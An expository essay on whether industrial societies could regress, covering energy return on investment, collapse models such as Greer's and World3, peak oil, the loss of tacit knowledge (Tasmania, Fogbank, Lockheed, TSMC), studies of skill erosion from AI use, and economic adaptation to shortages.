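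Studies usually combine oil and gas because the same companies, and often the same wells, produce both. Nathan Gagnon, Hall and Luke Brinker estimated the worldwide EROI of oil and gas at about 26 in 1992, 35 in 1999 and 18 in 2006. In a 2014 review, Hall and two colleagues put oil and gas at around 20, wind at 18 and solar panels at 10. By these figures, solar power appears to have a lower EROI than oil, but still well above the level at which net energy falls steeply.

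### Where to measure

These figures compare oil at the well with electricity from a solar panel, but refining and transporting the oil takes more energy. In 2019 Paul Brockway and colleagues calculated a global figure for fossil fuels of about 30 at extraction, in line with earlier work, but only about 6 for the petrol, electricity and other fuels that reach the customer. Most of the apparent advantage of fossil fuels over renewables disappears at that later stage.

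A petrol engine wastes most of its fuel as heat, while an electric motor turns most of its electricity into motion. In 2024 Emmanuel Aramendia, Brockway and others therefore measured EROI at the next stage, useful energy, meaning the motion, heat and light that people want. Their figure for fossil fuels was about 8.5 at delivery, somewhat higher than in the earlier study, but only 3.5 at the useful stage. They calculated that renewable electricity with an EROI of about 4.6 would provide as much net useful energy as fossil fuels do. Published estimates for wind and solar are mostly well above that. *World Energy Outlook 2026*, the International Energy Agency's latest annual report on where energy supply is heading, also puts a strong focus on useful energy, for the first time in the series (Evans 2026, in *IEA*).

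The low estimates for solar power come from counting more of the energy needed to supply it. Daniel Weißbach and colleagues (2013) included the storage a plant would need to supply power on demand, which cut their EROI for solar panels in Germany from 3.9 to 1.6 and for wind from 16 to 3.9. Ferruccio Ferroni and Robert Hopkirk (2016) also counted the energy behind wages and interest payments, and arrived at 0.8 for solar panels in Switzerland and similar places. Because that is below 1, the panels would use more energy than they supply.

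Marco Raugei and many colleagues replied that this estimate was too low by about a factor of ten. They found out-of-date figures and double counting in it, and they objected that it included wages for solar panels but compared them with a nuclear plant for which wages were left out. The objection seems right to me, since it is hard to see how the comparison could be fair unless wages were treated the same way for both.

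Storage is a more serious problem, since a grid that runs mostly on sun and wind needs batteries, spare lines or backup plants, all of which take energy to build. But a grid doesn't need separate storage for every panel or turbine, because when one region is calm, another is often windy. Aramendia and colleagues allowed for intermittency under several scenarios, and renewables still came out above 4.6.

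It would be very odd for solar panels to be as cheap as they are if they took more energy to make than they returned. In 2025 a panel cost about 10 US cents per watt of capacity, enough to buy one or two kilowatt-hours of industrial electricity in China, and each watt should generate 30 kilowatt-hours or more over its life. Prices are only a rough check, because frames, wiring and installation add to the cost and some makers were selling at a loss.

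### Greer's model of upkeep

A society needs more than energy to keep going, and the American writer John Michael Greer built a more general model around upkeep. He began by objecting to Tainter's view that a collapse takes no more than a few decades. By the dates in Tainter's own book, the Western Roman Empire took 310 years to fall, Minoan Crete about 300 and the lowland Maya about 150. Rome also fell in steps. Each crisis left a simpler society that held together for a while, until its upkeep also became too great.

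In *How Civilizations Fall* (2005), which he put online after several attempts to find a journal that would consider it, Greer divides what a society has into resources it hasn't yet used, capital, and waste. Capital includes workers, institutions and knowledge as well as buildings and tools. All of it wears out, some through use and some just through age. He writes M(p) for the production needed to replace what wears out, and C(p) for the new capital that the society actually produces:

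- C(p) > M(p): the society expands
- C(p) = M(p): it holds steady
- C(p) < M(p): it contracts

Expansion reinforces itself, because new capital helps to make more capital, but it also leaves more to maintain. How a contraction goes depends on whether the society has been using its resources faster than nature or new discoveries replace them.

A society with 1,000 units of capital, 5 per cent of which wears out each year, needs to produce 50 units a year for upkeep. If it produces only 40, its capital shrinks. With renewable resources and production steady at 40, the decline stops at 800 units of capital, where upkeep is also 40. Greer calls this a maintenance crisis. But if the good ores and soils are gone, output depends on how much capital the society can use to exploit the poor ones. If production is always 4 per cent of capital, it never covers upkeep, and capital keeps shrinking. Greer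 calls the extreme case catabolic collapse, after the process by which a starving body breaks down its own tissue.

He places imperial China near the milder end. Dynasties fell and the population dropped steeply, but the farmland recovered and a new dynasty could build on it. The Maya are near the severe end because, on his account, they exhausted their soil while putting labour into monuments that produced nothing. Rome had lived on conquered wealth, which it could take only once. The eastern empire survived because the split rid it of its most expensive territory. The West had only a third as much revenue as the East and more than twice as much northern frontier to defend.

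These cases fit the model, but Greer chose them after he had the idea, and he measures none of the model's quantities. He acknowledges this, and calls treating all resources as a single variable a "radical oversimplification".

In national accounts, statisticians estimate something close to M(p), the value of capital that wears out or becomes obsolete each year. In the United States, this depreciation rose from roughly an eighth of output in 1970 to about a sixth now. Gross investment is about a fifth of output, so the country still adds more capital than it loses, though by a smaller margin than it used to. Part of the increase in depreciation comes from computers and software, which firms replace after a few years because better ones are available. Depreciation includes this replacement as well as the rusting of bridges, so a rise does not necessarily mean that infrastructure is decaying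 faster than people can repair it.

Greer assumes that replacements for a depleted resource also get harder to find, until a society can use only what nature renews. That may be too gloomy for metals, which people can recycle. Sunlight supplies energy at thousands of times the rate people use it, but collecting that energy takes a great deal of capital, which also wears out. A move to solar power therefore eases the depletion problem in Greer's model but adds to the upkeep problem. EROI is one way to estimate how much it adds.

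### World3 and the limits to growth

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) put similar ideas into a computer model of the whole world. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called the model World3. It tracks population, industrial capital, farmland, pollution and non-renewable resources from 1900 to 2100.

In the scenario the team called the standard run, factories produce goods and more factories, and both use up resources. While more than about 60 per cent of the original resources remain, obtaining them takes only 5 per cent of industrial capital. That share rises to 20 per cent when 40 per cent of the resources remain, and to half when 30 per cent remain. This leaves less output for building new factories, until investment no longer covers wear and tear, and industry shrinks. Farms then get less fertiliser and machinery,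 and food production falls. Population keeps growing for a while because so many people are young, and then death rates rise.

In the model, growth continues past what the world can support because pollution takes years to cause harm and families take a generation to become smaller. In the standard run, industrial output starts to fall in the mid-2020s and population in the mid-2030s, according to *Limits to Growth was right about collapse*.

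In *Update to limits to growth* (2021), Gaya Herrington compared four scenarios from the model with data on population, food, industrial output, pollution and other variables. The data best fitted a scenario with twice the original resources, in which pollution causes a collapse, and one with very rapid technological progress, in which output declines more moderately. Growth halts in both within about a decade of her study. The standard run, which had fitted best in Graham Turner's earlier comparisons, was no longer among the closest two.

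A good match up to 2020 shows that the model describes growth well, but many models with no collapse would describe it well too. Herrington herself noted that the four scenarios diverge much more after 2020 than before it. News reports often overstated the comparison by treating it as confirmation that collapse was coming.

Nebel and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, adjusted the model's settings to fit the data better. The recalibrated model still overshoots and collapses in the coming decade, but most of the peaks are higher and come a few years later. The settings that changed most included the lifetime of industrial capital and the delay before pollution does harm. But the timing of the collapse depends heavily on how large the remaining resources are and how quickly extraction costs rise, and data from a period of growth can't determine either.

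Some evidence already counts against the new dates. In *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, one analyst added figures for motor vehicle production to the recalibrated graph. The curve for industrial output implies a slump in the world economy by 2025 or earlier, but vehicle production has not fallen with it. *Limits to Growth Update* describes a newer evaluation, according to which the model has the direction right but the decline will come later and more gradually. That may be true, but defenders of a forecast would probably say the same whenever its date had passed, so the revised forecast needs a date by which it can be checked.

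Economists have objected to World3 since the 1970s, and William Nordhaus was among the first. The model has no prices, so a shortage of copper can't encourage anyone to use aluminium. It also treats all non-renewable resources as one stock, which in the standard run would last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. The model's defenders answer that the scenario with doubled resources still ends in collapse, from pollution. This is a fair reply about resources, but the dispute then depends on how harmful pollution will be and how much people will spend on controlling it. The model also represents pollution with a single variable, which is no easier to check than the single resource stock.

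### What became of peak oil

The most public test of these ideas was a forecast of oil production. In 1956 the Shell geologist M. King Hubbert reasoned that output from an oil region rises, peaks when about half the recoverable oil is gone, and then falls. He predicted that American production would peak between about 1965 and 1970. It peaked in 1970, and Hubbert became famous.

Hubbert's forecast for the world was much less accurate. He expected production to peak around 2000 at about 34 million barrels a day, and the world now uses roughly three times that. In 1998 the geologists Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère predicted that conventional oil would start to decline before 2010. Their prediction was more accurate than people tend to remember, since the International Energy Agency said in 2010 that conventional crude had probably peaked in 2006. But high prices made it worthwhile to extract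 oil from shale and tar sands, and total supply kept growing. Hubbert's method assumes a fixed amount of recoverable oil, but that amount depends on price and technology.

The pessimists can still point to the cost of upkeep. The agency calculated in 2025 that almost 90 per cent of investment in oil and gas production since 2019 had gone into offsetting decline in existing fields. If investment stopped, oil output would fall by about 8 per cent a year. Oil supply therefore depends on companies continuing to spend heavily just to keep output level, which they have so far been able to do.

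Most of the argument has since moved from when oil will run short to when demand for it will fall. In the agency's 2025 outlook, a scenario that counts only policies already in force had oil demand growing until 2050, according to New Energy World's *IEA scenarios see no oil demand peak before 2050* (2025). The main scenario in the 2026 outlook also counts firm plans, and has the world using just over 101 million barrels a day in 2035, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035*. If governments respond to this year's crisis with the further measures they are considering, demand would be 97 million barrels a day in 2035 and 85 million by 2050. Electric vehicles account for much of the reduction.

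### What is replacing it

Solar power supplied more than a quarter of the growth in the world's energy supply in 2025, the first time a modern renewable source had contributed the most, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources*. Natural gas came next with 17 per cent. The agency expects another 3.6 terawatts of solar capacity between 2026 and 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). For comparison, the world's nuclear plants had a total capacity of 0.42 terawatts in 2024, although they produce several times as much electricity per unit of capacity as solar plants do.

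In the 2025 outlook, solar power grows by 344 per cent and wind by 178 per cent by 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *IEA*. Evans says the main scenarios have changed little since. In the 2026 edition, renewables become the world's largest source of energy in the early 2040s.

Nuclear power grows more slowly. In the main scenario, capacity rises from 420 gigawatts in 2024 to 592 in 2035 and 886 in 2050, according to World Nuclear News' *Energy crisis reinforces comeback of nuclear power, says IEA* (2026). Capacity in 2050 is 825 gigawatts with only the policies now in force, and 1,203 in a scenario built to reach net-zero emissions. Almost 90 gigawatts were under construction in mid-2026, the most for over 35 years.

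The agency stresses that none of its scenarios is a forecast. Its past errors on solar power were mostly underestimates. Through much of the 2010s, its outlooks showed installation levelling off, but installation kept rising. The scenarios count total energy, so they don't directly address the worry about net energy.

Solar output should rise by about 600 terawatt-hours in 2026, according to IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*. If new panels take a year to generate as much energy as was used to build them, building them takes the equivalent of about 600 terawatt-hours. World electricity consumption was 28,600 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, so building the panels would take roughly 2 per cent of that, or about 6 per cent even if generating that energy took three years.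 The world can spare that much energy, and the panels then produce electricity for decades.

Electricity makes up only about 23 per cent of final energy consumption, rising to nearly 30 per cent in the main scenario. Most of the rest would still come from burning fuel, including nearly all the energy for ships and aircraft. The agency also warns that inadequate grids and charging networks could slow the shift to electricity. The outlook therefore gives good reason to doubt that the world is about to run out of energy, but much less support for the idea that it could soon do without oil.

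### Shortage and interruption

An interrupted oil supply is different from a shortage of oil in the ground, though the two are easily confused. The Gulf's customers had lost 2.8 billion barrels by November 2026 because ships couldn't get the oil out, but it was still in the ground and the cost of pumping it had barely changed. A stockpile can cover that kind of gap, which ends when the route reopens. If the oil itself were running low, stocks would only postpone the problem, and extraction would keep getting more expensive even with every route open.

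The theories of Tainter, Greer and the World3 team are about shortage, so an oil crisis caused by war doesn't confirm them. Such a crisis could be indirectly relevant if a society with few spare resources had to put off repairs to pay for fuel and never caught up on them.

The shift to solar power also makes countries less vulnerable to interruptions in trade. If a country that imports its oil is cut off, its cars stop once its stocks are gone. If it loses its supplier of solar panels, it can keep running the ones it has, usually for twenty or thirty years, while it looks for another supplier or learns to make them.

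## The view that skilled knowledge can be lost

A country that loses its supplier of solar panels has decades to learn to make its own, but learning will be slow if nobody there has ever done it. Some writers think a society can lose skills because too few people practise them, even when it has plenty of energy and open trade. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich developed the best-known mathematical model of this idea in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) to explain why the people of Tasmania had so few kinds of tool.

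### Tasmania and the number of learners

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from the rest of Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans began arriving in the eighteenth century, the islanders' toolkit had about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and multi-pronged fishing spears. The islanders had once made bone tools as well. At one site, stone tools outnumber bone tools by three to one about 7,000 years ago and by fifteen to one about 4,000 years ago, and after that the bone tools disappear. Fish bones disappear from the island's sites at around the same time, and early European visitors described the islanders' disgust when offered fish.

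In Henrich's model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person around. Most copies turn out worse than the original, but a few turn out better, through luck or experiment. Let α be the amount by which a typical copy falls short, β a measure of how much the copies vary, and N the number of learners. In each generation, average skill changes by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N),

where ln is the natural logarithm and 0.577 is a mathematical constant that comes from the bell-like curve Henrich chose for the spread of copies. The −α is what copying loses. The rest is how far the best of N copies is likely to beat a typical one, and it grows with N because a bigger crowd is more likely to contain someone outstanding, whom the next generation can copy. Skill therefore declines whenever N is below

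e^(α/β − 0.577).

If α/β is 7, a society needs about 616 learners to keep a skill from declining. If α/β is 8, it needs about 1,674, and each further increase of one multiplies the number by about 2.7. Henrich puts the number of learners (N) in Tasmania at 800 to 1,000, since only some of the 4,000 or so islanders would have been learning any one craft. Suppose that isolation cut the pool from 4,000 learners to 800. The easier skill (α/β = 7) would still improve, but by 0.3β per generation instead of 1.9β. The harder skill (α/β = 8) would go from gaining 0.9β per generation to losing 0.7β. This would explain why the islanders' stone tools got slightly better while their bone tools disappeared.

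An older explanation was that the islanders dropped tools that weren't worth the trouble in a cold maritime climate. Henrich points out that Tierra del Fuego is colder still, yet people there kept bows, seal nets, barbed spears and sewn canoes. They were at least twice as numerous and exchanged ideas with larger groups to the north. This is a good answer to the climate explanation, though it rests largely on comparing two places. A bigger weakness is that Henrich had no measurements of α or β for any real tool, so he could choose values that fit.

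Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and the account of lost skills it was meant to explain. They say the bone point is the only kind of object that archaeologists know the islanders stopped making. Bone points were also easy to make, by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Afterwards the islanders still made woven baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes, all of which take more skill. If there had been too few learners to keep up difficult crafts, the canoes should have disappeared before the bone points. Henrich's longer list includes things that the islanders may never have had. He finds their absence just as puzzling, but the absence of a skill that people never had is not evidence of loss.

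Vaesen and colleagues also object that people in small societies mostly learn crafts from their parents and seldom seek out the best craftsman. In simulations where everyone copies a parent, or copies whatever is most common, skill does not depend on the number of learners. Henrich had considered learning from parents and found that the critical number of learners stays the same as long as people copy the best some of the time. But his formula appears to make the generous assumption that children, on average, copy their parents without any loss of skill.

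Vaesen and colleagues then reviewed eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible cause of tool complexity. Two found that larger populations had more complex tools and six did not. Four of those six found an effect only from environmental risk, with more elaborate tools among people whose food supply was unreliable. Defenders of the model can reply that N includes the neighbours people learn from, so the headcount of a single society may be the wrong number to test.

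Laboratory experiments haven't settled the matter either. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of two to sixteen men play a computer game in which they designed an arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net. The net design deteriorated less in the larger groups. In 2019 Nicolas Fay and colleagues had 543 people make paper planes after seeing the planes of one, two or four predecessors. The planes improved over the generations only when people had seen one predecessor's planes, possibly because several designs at once were too much to take in. The model may still hold for very small groups learning very hard skills, but Tasmania no longer looks like a clear example of it.

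In Henrich's formula, the population that matters is the number of people who learn a particular trade, which is tiny for some modern trades. Eight billion learners ought to be enough to sustain almost any skill, but a pool of 40 specialists could sustain only skills with α/β below about 4.3. Drawings, manuals and measuring instruments make copying much more accurate than it was in Tasmania, so the knowledge most at risk is whatever a manual leaves out.

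### Knowledge that is hard to write down

Tacit knowledge is skill that people acquire through practice and can't fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. Its opposite, explicit knowledge, is what people can put into documents or computer files that others can copy. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes this definition from Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, two University of Edinburgh researchers who argued in 1995 that the world could forget how to make nuclear weapons.

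The ability to build an atomic bomb could be lost, although most people assume it couldn't because the physics is in textbooks. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, point out that the wartime physicists made a similar mistake when they expected designing the bomb to be simple once they had the plutonium. Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch of the American design, with measurements and a detailed description. Soviet physicists were excellent and Stalin gave the work top priority, yet copying the bomb took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain also took longer than the original project, although several British scientists had worked on the first bomb.

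The two researchers acknowledge that the Soviet delay was partly due to the destruction left by the war and the need to build an industry to produce plutonium. So the four years are an upper limit on the delay caused by missing know-how. Their interviews are better evidence. American weapons laboratories had design programs of up to a million lines of code, but the designers insisted that these did not replace human judgement. Only a few dozen fully experienced designers remained in the United States, and the number was falling as people retired.

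Mackenzie and Spinardi conclude that if such people die without training successors, someone would have to go through something like the original invention again. Nick Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, lists the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse. But the original invention took under four years, and a determined state could repeat it, though this would be expensive. Mackenzie and Spinardi also allow that someone willing to take short cuts could make a crude bomb fairly quickly.

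The United States had to relearn how to make Fogbank, a secret material known by its code name and used in some American nuclear warheads. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it until about 1989 and then dismantled most of the equipment. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, decided it needed more Fogbank to refurbish an ageing model. The congressional auditor GAO reported in 2009 that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had left.

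The agency planned to relearn the process on a small pilot plant while it built a new factory. But it stopped funding the pilot work for a time, and the factory opened about a year late. In March 2007 the final batches turned out to be faulty. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead came a year late, in September 2008. These problems cost $69 million, of which $22 million went on fixing production, $23 million on developing a substitute and $24 million on keeping the assembly plant ready during the delay.

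According to a Los Alamos report summarised in TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, the problem arose because the new Fogbank was purer than the old and lacked an impurity that the warhead needed. Engineers had to change the process to put it back. If nobody in the 1980s had realised that the impurity mattered, even complete records of what people knew then might not have mentioned it.

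The agency denied that it had forgotten anything. In the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency says that any new plant for such a complicated material would have had early problems, though it admits that retirements made them worse. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because an organisation can have a recipe and still be unable to follow it. GAO also puts much of the blame on management. The agency had considered an easier substitute in 2000 but dropped the idea because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. An internal review of an earlier warhead programme had already warned that this assumption was often wrong.

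The loss was real but small. The $69 million was about 2 per cent of the programme's estimated cost of $3.1 billion, and by 2009 the agency was describing the new material as at least as good as the old. Lost capabilities may be recoverable after longer gaps too. In the Department of Energy's *NNSA and DOE partners mark major achievement in nuclear materials recovery*, an official says that a project to extract rare plutonium and curium from old reactor targets has restored capabilities lost since the Cold War. But in both cases a rich government badly wanted the material, had working laboratories and could buy whatever equipment it needed.

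### How fast a factory forgets

Fogbank shows that forgetting happens, but not how fast. The economist Lanier Benkard tried to measure the speed in *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), using Lockheed's records of the labour used to build each L-1011 TriStar airliner. Aircraft makers usually need fewer hours for each successive plane because workers get better at the job. Lockheed's hours per plane fell at first, but rose again after orders slumped in the mid-1970s.

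An ordinary learning curve can't produce that rise, since it counts every plane a factory has ever made and the count never falls. Benkard let experience leak away instead:

experience this month = δ × experience last month + planes made last month.

The more experience Lockheed had, the fewer hours the next plane should take. Benkard then estimated δ at about 0.96, the value that best matched the recorded hours. On this estimate the company lost about 4 per cent of its experience each month, or nearly 40 per cent a year. A factory making one plane a month would never have more than 25 planes' worth of experience. If it stopped for three years it would have about 23 per cent of its experience left, and after ten years less than 1 per cent.

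Benkard thought much of the forgetting came from turnover, because layoffs removed some workers and moved others to unfamiliar jobs. An earlier study by Linda Argote and colleagues found even faster forgetting in the shipyards that built America's wartime Liberty ships, where only about 3 per cent of knowledge survived a year.

Later researchers lowered these estimates. Peter Thompson (2007) checked original shipyard records in the National Archives and found much less forgetting, and possibly none. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement 2011) reports a challenge to Benkard by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski. They examined strikes at Lockheed and at McDonnell Douglas, where two of them had worked as economists. Costs rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to normal. They also found that parts shortages, which can be mistaken for forgetting, explained most of the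 extra cost when McDonnell Douglas increased production, and probably some of Lockheed's too.

The strikes are a weak test of what happens after a closure, however, because managers kept the line moving and the same workers came back to the same jobs. Even so, 4 per cent a month is probably too high for a factory that is still running. In Benkard's model, a factory that has lost all its experience can still make planes, though they cost as much as the first few did, as long as it has the drawings, the suppliers and someone willing to pay.

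### Skilled workers and long gaps

Industries lose experience when workers retire, even if they never stop operating. In rich countries, the energy industry has about 2.4 workers nearing retirement for each one under 25, according to the International Energy Agency's 2025 report on employment. The US Environmental Protection Agency has said about a third of the people who run the country's water and sewage plants could retire within ten years.

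These figures sound worse than they are. Many people enter skilled trades after 25, so a low number of very young workers doesn't mean nobody will replace the old ones. It is also roughly normal for a third of workers to retire over ten years, since that implies an average career of about thirty years. Employers can also raise pay, delay retirements or recruit abroad. Skilled mechanics can sometimes manage without their usual support, as those who maintain Western airliners in Russia have since 2022. A shortage becomes dangerous when training replacements takes longer than the remaining experts plan to stay, and national averages can't show where that is happening.

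Nuclear construction gives a better idea of how much delay and expense a long gap can cause. When the French company EDF started building the Flamanville 3 reactor in 2007, nobody had begun a reactor in France for sixteen years. EDF expected the job to take about five years and cost €3.3 billion. It took seventeen years and cost about €13 billion, partly because welders had to redo many faulty welds. In a 2019 review, the former car executive Jean-Martin Folz blamed a general loss of skills, along with an unfinished design and an unrealistic budget. The two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, the first that American companies had both started and finished in decades, were completed about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate.

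South Korea, which had never stopped building reactors, completed four in the United Arab Emirates between 2020 and 2024 at a much lower cost per unit of capacity. That fits the idea that builders need to keep in practice, but lower wages and a design that Korean firms had already built at home also helped. Practice doesn't always make reactors cheaper. Arnulf Grubler found in 2010 that France's costs had risen even during the 1970s and 1980s, when it was building reactors one after another. So the break in construction probably explains only part of the overrun. France and the United States both eventually got working reactors, and the second unit at Vogtle cost less than the first.

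### Moving chipmaking to Arizona

If practical skill is so hard to write down, it should also be hard to move to another country. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced computer chips, and in 2020 it announced a factory in Arizona that would start production in 2024. In 2023 it delayed production until 2025, saying too few workers had the expertise to install the equipment. It brought in technicians from Taiwan, over the objections of local unions, and sent hundreds of American recruits to Taiwan for a year or more of training. By 2024 about half of the factory's roughly 2,200 employees had come from Taiwan.

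Production began in late 2024. In October of that year, Bloomberg reported that the yield, or share of usable chips, in early runs was about 4 percentage points higher than at comparable factories in Taiwan. Yield is a good measure of skill because a chip goes through hundreds of steps and a small error in any of them can ruin it. The company had taken one of the world's most difficult manufacturing processes to a country with little recent experience of it, and within about four years it was getting results as good as at home.

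We would expect both the delays and the results if tacit knowledge matters, because TSMC moved the knowledge mainly by moving people. That is encouraging for a country that wants to depend less on a single supplier and can pay for it, but much less so for one trying to replace Taiwanese chips after Taiwan's factories had gone, with no experienced engineers to bring over. The Arizona factory also used machines from the same Dutch, Japanese and American suppliers as the factories in Taiwan. If those suppliers had been in trouble too, the engineers would have had few machines to work with.

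### Old software and the people who understand it

Jonathan Blow, the designer of the video game *Braid*, argued in his 2019 talk *Preventing the Collapse of Civilization* that software is already in decline. He thinks technology gets worse unless each generation makes an effort to teach it to the next, and he cites lost Roman techniques as evidence that this has happened before. He says computers are now so fast that they hide how wasteful and unreliable programs have become, and that users put up with faults that would once have embarrassed a programmer. He also argues that most programmers rely on ready-made tools without knowing much about how they work, and that the few who could rebuild those tools are not passing on enough of what they know.

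Blow's evidence is mostly a collection of bugs he had run into, which can't show that software is worse than it used to be. People use far more software than they did in 1990, so they would see more faults even if each program had improved. Most programmers don't understand the lower layers, but that isn't obviously a problem, just as most drivers don't need to know how to build an engine. It would matter if fewer people could write an operating system or a compiler (a program that turns human-written code into instructions for a machine), but Blow doesn't measure how many can.

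The harm from old software is easier to document. Many American states pay unemployment benefits through systems written in COBOL, a programming language from 1959 that few young programmers learn. When claims soared in April 2020, the governor of New Jersey asked for volunteers who knew it. The economist Michael Navarrete later estimated that card spending fell by about 2.8 percentage points more in states with these old systems than in states with newer ones, as people waited longer for their money. This was serious harm, but the states had not lost the technology, because enough people still knew COBOL. They could also have replaced the systems earlier if they had been willing to pay.

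Language models can now read and rewrite old code, so a program is less likely to become unintelligible when its last expert retires. But they may also give people less reason to become experts.

### Does relying on AI erode skill?

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using an AI system to point out suspicious growths during some colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one growth of the kind that can become cancer in 28.4 per cent of unaided examinations before the system arrived and 22.4 per cent afterwards. These experienced doctors seem to have lost skill within months. But the researchers didn't assign patients at random, so the later patients examined without AI may have differed from the earlier ones.

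In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of the AI company Anthropic randomly assigned half of 52 programmers to use an AI assistant while learning an unfamiliar set of programming tools. On a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, and the assistant hadn't made people significantly faster. Participants who asked it for explanations tended to do better than those who let it write everything, although they may have been keener to learn. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in an experiment on nearly a thousand Turkish school pupils. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did worse in a later exam than pupils who had practised without one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm.

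AI can also spread tacit knowledge. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) followed about 5,000 customer service workers whose employer gave them an AI tool that suggested replies based on patterns in past conversations. Workers using it resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour, and beginners gained the most, apparently because the tool passed on habits of the best workers. When the tool broke down, workers who had been using it were still faster than before they got it, so they had kept at least some of the skill.

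How people use the tool therefore seems to matter a lot. But all four studies measure individuals over months at most. A society would regress technologically only if it lost the machines that did the work and no longer had people who could do it themselves, and no study has run long enough to show whether societies are running out of such people.

### A shrinking population

Henrich's worry about numbers has a modern counterpart, because women in most countries now have too few children to sustain the population in the long run. The economist Charles Jones examined the consequences in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). People produce new ideas, which everyone can then use. In the simplest version of his model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people. If the population shrinks by a constant percentage each year, that rate falls by the same percentage, and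 technology approaches a ceiling.

The ceiling on technology is e^(g/η) times its present level, where g is the present growth rate and η is the rate at which population shrinks. If growth starts at 2 per cent a year and population falls by 1 per cent a year, the ceiling is e², or about 7.4 times the present level.

This is too optimistic if new ideas get harder to find, as Bloom and his colleagues found. Let θ stand for how quickly that happens. The ceiling is then

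(1 + θg/η)^(1/θ)

times the present level. With θ at 3, close to Bloom's estimate for the American economy as a whole, technology doesn't quite double before it levels off. Jones suggests that growth might continue if machines took over enough of the work of finding ideas.

Jones finds stagnation rather than regress because he assumes that nobody ever forgets anything. In his model, the last ten thousand people on Earth would still have every technology that eight billion had developed, including microchips, although they could hardly staff the factories. The outcome changes if new ideas add 2.5 per cent to technology each year and forgetting removes 0.5 per cent, so that growth again starts at 2 per cent. In the simple version of the model, with population falling by 1 per cent a year, forgetting would cancel out new ideas after about 160 years, when the population had shrunk to a fifth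 of its present size. From then on, technology would regress.

The 0.5 per cent is only an illustration. Estimates of forgetting in the wartime shipyards alone range from about 97 per cent a year to possibly zero. Neither the shipyard studies nor Benkard's covered anything as large as an economy, where many firms practise the same skill and can hire each other's workers.

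## The view that industrial economies adapt

Crude oil rose from $3.50 a barrel in 1972 to a peak of $37 in 1980, after the exporters' cartel OPEC restricted supply and production fell in Iran and Iraq because of revolution and war. Industrial countries went through recessions and high inflation, but they didn't lose the ability to make anything important. By 1986, spending on crude had fallen back to its old share of world output, according to Baqaee and Farhi's *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019). Many economists expect most shortages to cause a few painful years followed by recovery.

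### How a shortage works itself out

When something becomes scarce, its price rises, and the buyers who need it least give it up first. When oil prices rose in the 1970s, drivers made fewer trips and households turned down the heating. Anyone with oil in storage had a reason to sell it, which gave others time to make changes that took longer.

Some of those changes meant replacing equipment. Oil produced about a quarter of the world's electricity in 1973 but about an eighth by the mid-1980s, because power companies turned to coal, gas and uranium. New American cars went about twice as far on a gallon in 1985 as in 1974, partly because Congress required it. High prices also made more expensive oil deposits worth extracting. Britain produced almost no oil in 1974 and about 2.5 million barrels a day a decade later, mostly from under the North Sea. OPEC lost so many customers that Saudi Arabia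 eventually raised its output to win some back, and the price collapsed.

A driver can cancel a trip today, but replacing a country's cars takes ten or fifteen years. An economy is therefore least flexible in the first weeks of a shortage, when people can do little except use up stocks and go without.

### Simon and the price of metals

The economist Julian Simon argued in *Resources and Population* that resource shortages eventually leave humanity better off than if the shortages had never happened, which is a much stronger claim than that economies recover. In his account, growing population and income push up the prices of natural resources, which leads people to look for new supplies. Most of them fail, but a few find new sources or substitutes that bring about the improvement.

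Simon measured scarcity by price. In *The Amazing Theory of Raw-Material Scarcity*, a chapter of his book *The Ultimate Resource 2*, he reasons that if traders expected copper to be expensive in ten years, they would buy it now and store it, and the price would rise at once. He contrasts this with the engineer's method of estimating how much ore is left and subtracting future use. In 1976 the scientist Earl Cook forecast a steep rise in the price of mercury, partly because the earth's supply of it is limited. The price soon began falling again. Many users were giving it up because it is poisonous, so the fall doesn't prove that mercury was plentiful, but it shows that demand can shrink before the ore runs out.

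In 1980 Simon made a bet with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who thought population growth would soon exhaust many resources. They staked $200 on each of five metals: chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. Ehrlich would win if the basket cost more in 1990 after adjusting for inflation. It cost $576 less, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque.

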